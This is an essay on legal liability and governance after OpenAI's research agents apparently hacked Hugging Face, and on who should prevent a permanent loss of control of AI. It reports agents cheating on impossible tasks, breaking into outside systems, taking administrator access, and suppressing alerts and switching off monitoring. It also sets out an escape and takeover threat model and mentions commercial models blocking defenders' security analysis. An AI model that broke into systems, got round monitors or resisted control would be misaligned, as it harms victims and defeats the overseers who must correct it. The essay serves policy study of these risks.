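The first lawsuit came from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit that wasn't the direct target of the attack. It sued on 29 September in San Francisco, as Lotz (2026) reported in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that LASST relies on California's computer-crime law, which covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer or causes someone else to. LASST also cites California's AB 316, which stops OpenAI from blaming the agents.

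LASST still has to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. It alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were running without proper safeguards, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. Proving this would help to show carelessness, but would not by itself show that OpenAI knew the agents were entering Hugging Face's computers. LASST may also have to show why it can sue over someone else's computers. It wants the court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit".

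California sued on 16 November and avoided both problems. Its unfair competition law lets the attorney general act against a company that misleads the public, and the state does not have to show that the company meant to break into anything. The state also claims that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights that a whole community shares. States have used nuisance law against the makers of lead paint and opioids, with mixed results.

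The state wants court orders changing how OpenAI works, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 from each of the two defendants for every violation. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. If it instead counted one violation for each of 10 million Californians who might have seen a misleading promise about safety, they would total $50 billion. A court is unlikely to award that much, but how it counts violations could matter more than anything else it decides about money.

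Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, quotes a company spokesman who said the lawsuit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI company has identified. That isn't a complete defence, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. Learned Hand gave this reason in 1932 when he ruled that tug owners were careless for not having working radios, although few other tugs had them. No ruling in either case had been reported by early December.

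The Senate, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), several US state attorneys general and the European Commission have also made inquiries. The Senate can question executives in public but can't fine them. The FTC can act against deceptive promises about safety. The Commission's powers under the EU AI Act generally don't cover research and testing on a model before it is released on the market, and the research model that led the attack was never going to be released.

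Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* that Anthropic has warned investors that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question. Congress could settle part of this question by passing the proposed bills on hacking by AI agents.

### Applying the four tests

OpenAI could have prevented the break-ins most easily, because it chose the models, switched off the safeguards and built the sandbox. For example, it could have removed the tasks that seemed impossible, which would have required little effort and taken away much of the reason to cheat. The test's creators had already said that some tasks might be impossible, and about 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board came from the 22% that no model had ever solved.

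Some Hugging Face users, who had left their credentials where anyone could find them, and Hugging Face itself, whose systems had flaws, could have helped prevent the break-ins. But neither knew that OpenAI was testing hundreds of skilled hacking agents behind a faulty barrier. Hugging Face should fix ordinary weaknesses, as any website must, but it shouldn't have to prepare for another company's experiments.

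Liability should work well in theory. Nobody has published a total for the losses, but OpenAI could probably pay them several times over, even without its insurers. The main weakness is that victims may not find out who harmed them. Suppose 80 incidents each cost outsiders $500,000, a total of $40 million. If victims could trace only 27 of them to OpenAI, the company would expect to pay at most $13.5 million, about a third of the harm. Any precaution would then be worth only a third as much to the company as to everyone else.

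Insurance matters little for losses of this size. The company should pay for the harm it carelessly caused. An insurer could cover part of it, but after this summer a sensible one would ask for proof that the sandbox worked.

Hugging Face had to respond first because only it could remove the agents from its servers. Its investigators tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers. The team instead ran an open model, GLM-5.2, on its own computers. AI developers could avoid blocking such work by approving security teams in advance.

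### What was left to governments

Governments still had to require reports, help trace attacks and make sure that someone independent could check internal tests.

A rule should require every developer to report its failures, because a company that reports all of them voluntarily looks worse than a rival that says nothing, and may be the only one sued. California's SB 53 already requires reports of serious incidents, but it counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, or if a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that shows a much greater risk of catastrophe. A break-in in which Hugging Face lost only time and money might not count. A better rule would cover any unauthorised entry into someone else's systems and require the developer to tell the victim as well as the state.

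Tracing the break-ins depended heavily on luck and volunteers. Hugging Face knew that AI agents had attacked it, but not whose they were. According to two people who spoke to Reuters, OpenAI employees learned that their agents were behind the RubyGems attack only after the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, found it. Police can order cloud companies to hand over records, and intelligence agencies can check whether a foreign state was involved. If the victim were a power company or an army, a government that couldn't trace the attack might blame another country for an American company's test. Developers should keep records of every outside system their agents contact, and search them quickly when a victim asks.

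OpenAI set the terms of the outside check. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at its offices, took no payment and read over a thousand unredacted transcripts. But OpenAI asked them to look at only a few days in July. They didn't examine the earlier incidents, the company's own investigation or its planned repairs, and OpenAI could remove confidential information from their findings. They reported that it had removed nothing important beyond what they noted and praised its cooperation, but a company that didn't want the review could have refused it.

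California's experience shows why the right to demand records matters, but also that it can work slowly. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, describes Bonta's complaint that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted messages. An inspector with a right to enter would not have to wait for the company to choose what to send. The licensed private verifiers that Hadfield and Clark propose could carry out these inspections.

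### What OpenAI changed and why

OpenAI stopped the hacking test on 20 July and shut down the research model by 25 July. It then further restricted the agents' internet access, isolated high-risk tests more strongly and expanded its monitoring of the models' written reasoning. If an alert suggests serious misbehaviour and staff can't rule out danger within 30 minutes, they are supposed to pause the activity. OpenAI says the expanded monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face.

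It made larger sacrifices in the autumn. A day after disclosing that its agents had visited US government websites, it announced a pause in training. It also delayed releasing a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers were worried about unauthorised behaviour.

OpenAI described its first repairs in detail a month before LASST sued, so lawsuits probably weren't the main reason for them. The training pause and the delay also came before California's case. The threat of liability may have had some effect before the lawsuits, since OpenAI brought in outside lawyers during its investigation, but publicity seems to have been the stronger pressure. The company also had a selfish reason to act, because its agents had gained administrator access to its research systems.

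Like liability, publicity puts pressure on a company only over incidents that people hear about. Reuters found that OpenAI had acknowledged some break-ins only after outsiders reported them. The new precautions also didn't solve the problem at once. Boone reports that in early October the company disclosed that agents working inside it had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. Someone outside OpenAI should therefore test whether the new monitors work.

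## Assigning the risk of losing control of AI permanently

OpenAI could shut down the agents that broke into Hugging Face once it knew they were its own. A loss of control is permanent when nobody can shut the AI down any more, and by then it is too late to assign the duties properly.

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it would be extremely costly or impossible. The loss is permanent if regaining control is impossible. Some experts think it could lead to human extinction. Others find this implausible because they think AI systems will never become capable enough or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

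Some of the reassuring evidence is now out of date. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that AI agents couldn't yet work alone for long enough to cause a permanent loss of control. But the Hugging Face break-in that July involved hundreds of agents cooperating for days. On 29 November Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the government, warned Prime Minister Andy Burnham about the risk. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes the institute's view that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". The institute added that it was highly uncertain.

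Nobody has a reliable probability of losing control of AI permanently. The panel of 272 experts gave a 9% chance of a catastrophe from misalignment by 2030, but people could recover from many of the catastrophes the experts had in mind.

People might also give up control gradually, by relying on AI for more and more decisions. Bengio and colleagues call this "passive" loss of control and treat it separately. No single company could prevent it, so preventing it would fall mainly to governments. The rest of this section deals with AI systems that actively undermine human control.

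### Five stages from training to no recovery

The path to a permanent loss has five stages: training, use inside the company, escape, attempted recovery and no recovery.

During training, a model can learn a goal that nobody intended. Bengio and colleagues describe an agent trained to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Only the developer can correct such an error at its source, because only the developer chooses the training data and rewards and can change the model. This makes the developer easily the cheapest cost avoider. Liability does little at this stage because nobody outside the company has been harmed, and insurers have no loss to cover. A government still has to set rules that bind every developer and decide how much risk the public should bear.

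But the developer may not know how to do its part. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports the institute's statement that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently does what its developers intend. The developer's duty of prevention must therefore include not training a model it can't show to be safe enough.

The second stage begins when the company starts using the model. ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German blog post about the institute's letter, reports that each OpenAI researcher directs almost six eight-hour days of agent work per working day, up from half a day at the start of the year. Anthropic reports that AI leads 26% of its research and development, up from less than 1% in February. About 30,000 agents run at once on its internal platform. If each took one action a minute, and a person needed a minute to check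 it, Anthropic would need 30,000 reviewers on duty at all times. In practice, other AI systems have to do most of the monitoring, and someone outside the company has to check that those systems work.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary plan for catastrophic risks, identifies AI use inside developers as the setting where sabotage by AI is most likely to matter in the near term. Models used there could influence how the developer trains their successors and distort the evidence about whether those successors are safe. The developer is also the deployer, so it decides what the agents can access and which actions they may take. Outsiders would struggle to sue over a danger they have never heard of, so rules and inspection have to take the place of liability.

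Escape is the third stage, when a model starts to run or act beyond the systems its developer controls. The developer should prevent this by containing its models, and cloud companies can help by checking who rents their computers. A power company that had given an agent control of its network would share the blame as the deployer. Liability and insurance work reasonably well for a small escape, but not for one that could lead to something worse.

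In the fourth stage, people try to regain control. The developer can switch off its own copies and tell others how to recognise the rest. Delay could make this much harder. If an escaped model doubled its copies once a day, one copy would become 512 in the nine days that OpenAI took to recognise its agents. Some might be abroad, and others might share a data centre with a hospital's records. Only governments can seize the servers, ask foreign police for help or decide that the hospital has to go offline.

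In the last stage, recovery has failed and no duty is left that anyone could carry out.

| Stage | Prevent | Verify | Respond | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Developer, within a risk limit set by governments | Independent experts with access to the model and its training records | Developer stops or retrains the model | Developer pays for the precautions |
| Use inside the company | Developer, by limiting what agents can access and do | Inspectors inside the company, with a regulator behind them | Developer suspends the agents; the regulator orders it to if it refuses | Developer pays for any damage |
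| Escape | Developer, by containment; cloud companies and deployers, by limiting access | Regulator checks containment and incident reports | Developer shuts down its copies and alerts victims and governments | Developer and its insurers, then any backstop |
| Attempted recovery | Governments and cloud companies, by stopping further spread | Governments confirm that no copies are left | Governments lead, with the developer's technical help | Developer as far as it can, then taxpayers and victims |
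| No recovery | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |

It is risky to rely on containment and recovery to stop models that safety tests missed, because a model clever enough to pass those tests with a dangerous goal would probably also be harder to contain and recapture. Preventing the problem early is therefore worth more than it might seem. Suppose there is a 10% chance that training produces a model that would resist control, a 5% chance that such a model escapes, and a 20% chance that recovery then fails. The chance of permanent loss is then 0.1%. If the chances of failure at the two later stages were 50% each, the total would be 2.5%, or 25 times as high.

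### Why nobody could pay

Human extinction would leave nobody to compensate. If people survived under AI systems they couldn't control, a court might still issue a judgment, but the developer's money might be worthless. Insurers and treasuries would also fail, since both rely on a working economy.

The remaining option is to charge the developer in advance. American agencies value preventing one death at $13 million. At that rate, 8 billion lives are worth about $104 quadrillion, or roughly 900 years of the world's economic output, not counting people who would have been born later.

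| Yearly chance of human extinction | Fee that would cover the expected harm |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $104 trillion |
| 1 in 1 million | $104 billion |
| 1 in 1 billion | $104 million |

A large developer could easily pay the lowest fee in the table, while the highest is close to the world's annual output. Experts' estimates of this risk vary at least as much as the table's rows. Trout's method of surveying experts could give a regulator an average of their guesses, but there would be no accidents to check it against. Someone has to decide directly whether a particular model is worth building, because no fee can settle that question.

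### Leaving the risk with developers

One proposal would leave the whole risk with developers and make them pay heavily for warning events, as in Weil's plan for punitive damages. The best argument for it is that the people who understand the models would make the decisions. A developer that ignored a small escape would also pay damages long before a large one could happen.

But courts would face the same pricing problem, because a jury would have no good way to choose between damages based on very different estimates of the risk. Suppose 80 losses of control like those OpenAI reported happened in a year with a 1 in 1 million chance of human extinction. Dividing the $104 billion of expected harm equally among the 80 incidents would mean damages of $1.3 billion for each. If the chance were 1 in 100 million, the right award would be $13 million, and if it were 1 in 10,000, it would be $130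 billion.

Warning events may also be a poor guide to the worst case. A model that could cause a permanent loss of control might behave well until nobody could stop it, and its developer would have paid no damages by then. Paying damages also wouldn't give a developer the right to accept the risk for everyone else. Heavy damages for small escapes are still useful because they make containment worth paying for, but they can't be the main protection.

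### Letting governments set the acceptable risk

Under the second proposal, governments decide how much risk is acceptable and enforce the limit, while developers do the technical work of staying below it. Developers can't accept a risk for the public or bind their rivals, so the proposal gives those tasks to governments. Koopman (2026), in *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency*, reports Burnham's view that governments should take the biggest decisions about AI. Anthropic agrees with much of this, writing in its policy that the best arrangement is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and judge whether their safety arguments are good enough.

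Somebody has to weigh the risk of advanced AI against the harm of delaying it. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent 1% of those deaths, a one-month delay would mean about 50,000 more deaths. The delay would be worth it if it cut the chance of human extinction by more than about 6 in a million. People could reasonably disagree about this, which is a good reason to give the decision to someone voters can remove.

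Enforcing the limit is harder than choosing it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of one case of serious core damage per 10,000 years of reactor operation. Engineers can estimate whether a reactor meets it from how often pumps and valves fail. Nobody has similar records for AI models that don't exist yet, so a developer could claim almost any level of risk for them. According to The Straits Times, the AI Security Institute found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems.

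The regulator's best option is to put the burden of proof on the developer. It can then refuse permission when the argument for safety is weak, without calculating the risk itself. This would sometimes block a safe model, which is acceptable when the alternative might be an irreversible loss of control.

Critics can also object that making governments responsible for this risk excuses developers. Suppose a developer working alone leaves a dangerous fault in 2% of its models. An inspector who catches 80% of faults would cut that to 0.4%. But if the developer became less careful because of the inspector, and 12% of its models had a fault, 2.4% would get through, which is more than with no inspector.

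This is a real danger, but the law can reduce it. Meeting a safety rule doesn't usually protect an American company from a negligence claim if reasonable care required more. The same should apply to the developer of an approved model, especially if it knew something it hadn't told the regulator. The government would be responsible for setting the limit, but a developer that breached it would still have failed in its own duty.

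A government in a race may be no more patient than a company. Suppose it believes that hurrying adds one percentage point to the chance of permanently losing control of AI, but that holding back would give a rival state a 10% chance of dominating it. If it considers domination half as bad as losing control of AI, holding back looks five times as dangerous as hurrying. The rival reasons the same way, so both hurry and face the extra risk without either getting ahead.

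### Taking over development

A government could also build the most advanced models itself. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop AI as capable as people. The safety argument for a government takeover is that it would end the race between companies in that country. The state could pause the work without losing customers, guard the models with its own intelligence agencies, and leave decisions about the work to elected leaders.

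But the commission wanted the programme to win a race with China, so the programme would have replaced a commercial race with a military one. A state takeover would also make the state responsible for both prevention and verification. The Soviet state designed, owned and inspected its own nuclear reactors. By 1983 Soviet engineers knew that inserting the control rods in one type of reactor could briefly increase its power, but the state had not fixed the fault when a reactor of that type exploded at Chernobyl in 1986.

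Secrecy would make a government AI project harder for outsiders to check, and American law protects the federal government from many lawsuits over its policy decisions. Victims of smaller accidents might therefore have less protection than they do against a private developer. Elected leaders might not control the project closely either, if few of them were allowed to know about it. A government takeover makes more sense for a few experiments that are too dangerous for any company than for frontier AI as a whole, and even those experiments would need an independent inspector.

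### Sharing the duty by treaty

States could instead share the duty by treaty. Of the four proposals, only this one could both bind every rival and give a say to every government whose people are at risk. It also addresses each government's reason to hurry, because holding back is much less dangerous when a government can verify that its rivals are doing the same.

The main objection is that an international agreement could take too long. The chemical weapons treaty, which provides for inspections of private factories, took more than a decade to negotiate, and Burnham has acknowledged that the world can't wait for the G20 leaders' summit in November 2027. The Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer was faster. Governments agreed it in 1987 and brought it into force in 1989. A few companies made most of those chemicals, and the protocol restricted trade with countries that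 stayed out. Frontier AI also has few producers, and they depend on specialised chips that few companies can make.

The other problem is that cheating would be hard to detect. Inspectors could find a large data centre by its electricity use, but they couldn't tell from outside whether it was being used to train a dangerous model or to answer customers' questions. They would need access to records that companies and armies want to keep secret. Any limit on computing would also need regular tightening as training became more efficient.

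The most sensible assignment combines parts of the proposals. Developers are responsible for preventing a permanent loss of control because they, unlike diplomats, can retrain the models. Each government sets and enforces a limit on risk, and a treaty stops governments from loosening their limits to get ahead. Until there is a treaty, national limits are still worth having, because most of the leading developers are in one country.

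### What developers promise alone

Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop training if its models' abilities far outstripped its safety research. An executive said such promises made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that some of the company's earlier commitments became recommendations for the whole industry.

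Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by an Anthropic insider on the day of the change, points out that the company had always reserved the right to revise its policy if rivals made no similar commitments. Both can be right, because a promise that can be revised is still worth something, but nobody should have treated it as a guarantee.

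Anthropic now promises, on its own, to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. Once AI is dramatically accelerating its research, it also plans to keep records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by staff or models. It recommends that every developer whose research has reached that point make a strong argument that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by themselves, but says it can't commit to following its industry-wide recommendations alone. Whether it would delay a very capable model depends on its competitors.

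| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a clear lead | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as the lead lasts |
| Every close rival has strong safety measures | To match or exceed them, delaying if necessary |
| A rival adopts a much better precaution that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |
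| The race is close and at least one rival is careless | To "strongly consider" pausing |

The last situation is the most worrying. The company promises least there because a pause might simply give the lead to the careless rival, and only a government could bind them both.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* had a stricter rule. If a model could fully automate AI research, OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. It could relax its safeguards if a rival released an equally dangerous model without comparable ones, but it had to announce this and remain more protective than the rival. The ai-monitor post reports that OpenAI has rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for self-improvement, which was one level below the threshold for a halt in that version.

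### Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research

The most important threshold for permanently losing control concerns AI that speeds up AI research. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* explains that more capable AI can do more research, which can produce even more capable AI. This could leave too little time to measure new abilities and test safeguards. The institute also thinks progress could slow, and notes that people still set research priorities.

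Anthropic's policy treats the threshold as met if the company observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate, plausibly because of automated research, and the trend seems likely to speed up further. In the policy's example, a normal year of progress makes training nine times as effective, through more computing and better methods. At double speed, one year would bring two years of progress and make training 81 times as effective (9 × 9).

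On 10 November 2026 Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself, though it was uncertain. The evaluator METR calculated from Anthropic's private August figures that progress was already 1.97 times as fast. METR thought Anthropic might plausibly have met the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned against that view.

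It was reasonable to act on a forecast, because test results show an acceleration only after the research behind it has happened. Anthropic admitted in the same filing that it had noticed an earlier acceleration only afterwards. But outsiders can't judge the forecast, since Anthropic removed much of the supporting evidence from METR's public assessment, saying the details could speed up other developers.

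The declaration doesn't require Anthropic to pause, and it may not even trigger the strictest outside review in the policy. That review applies when a model crosses the threshold and Anthropic has removed important evidence from its public report. Anthropic says that it has crossed the threshold as a company but that its newest released model hasn't. Anthropic should remove the doubt by treating the review as mandatory now. It has also warned investors that, as AI does more of its work, parts of the company may become difficult for people to understand and control.

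### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside checks became stronger in the autumn. On 15 October Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

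These evaluators can see problems in the second stage that no outsider could find, such as agents with more access than their work needs. Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. The comparison is fair on access, but bank examiners report to a government agency that can fine the bank or restrict its business. METR can only publish its findings, and a company could withdraw METR's invitation just when those findings became embarrassing.

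Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the company's first filing that it will accept embedded evaluators even if its rivals don't, but will take other steps to slow frontier AI development only if the whole industry does. He also takes the filing to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve self-improving AI. A company in that position can't be the final judge of whether self-improvement is going too fast.

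### The Manchester Compact and emergency plans

Britain wants the G20, which includes the United States, China and the European Union, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI during its presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), lists four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
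- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The first principle covers prevention and response, and the next two would support verification. None specifies who sets the acceptable level of risk, who could order a developer to stop, or who pays. The principles are early, and the AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami. But G20 agreements aren't legally binding, so each member would still have to pass its own laws. Britain is putting an international agreement ahead of a dedicated domestic law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). That order makes more sense for limits that would put British companies at a disadvantage than for inspection powers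 or emergency plans, which Britain could adopt alone.

Burnham has also created a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. Britain's practical emergency measures are mostly about cyberattacks. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would bring data centres under its security rules and require companies to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The government also planned to publish a national cyber plan on 9 December. The bill and the plan would both help if an escaped model broke into British networks.

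Governments would need to prepare further for a loss of control. In a cyberattack, officials can usually assume that the computer's owner wants the intruder out and that disconnecting the machine will help, but an escaped model might be running on legally rented servers in several countries at once. Governments would need to decide in advance who can order a data centre to shut down, how hospitals would manage without it, and whom to call abroad, and they would need to practise the response. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act wouldn't reach copies outside the developer's own systems.

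### Duties that nobody holds

No public authority has said what chance of permanently losing control of AI is acceptable, so a handful of people at each company currently decide for everyone. Developers that sign the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models commit to assessing loss of control, but each can propose its own criteria for accepting the risk. At Anthropic, the chief executive and one other officer decide whether to go ahead. The board and an outside trust must also approve if the case for doing so depends heavily on rivals being dangerous too.

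Nobody has clear authority to make all the leading developers slow down together. A national government can order only its own companies to slow down, and competition law may stop companies from agreeing among themselves to do it. Amodei has outlined a plan for a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself, which would need someone to enforce it.

It is also unclear who would lead a search for an escaped model across several countries. The developer would know the most about the model, the cloud companies would have the records, and each country's police would have authority only within its borders. A short agreement naming a lead agency and a contact in each country would cost almost nothing, and governments could sign one long before they agree on a treaty.

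The last gap is in independent checking of the safety evidence. Anthropic warns in its policy that AI systems may soon do much of the research behind its safety assessments and might be able to manipulate it. If that happens, someone independent should repeat the most important tests without using the developer's models. METR and the other evaluators have the skills to do some of this, but no law requires anyone to do it or provides the computers they would need.
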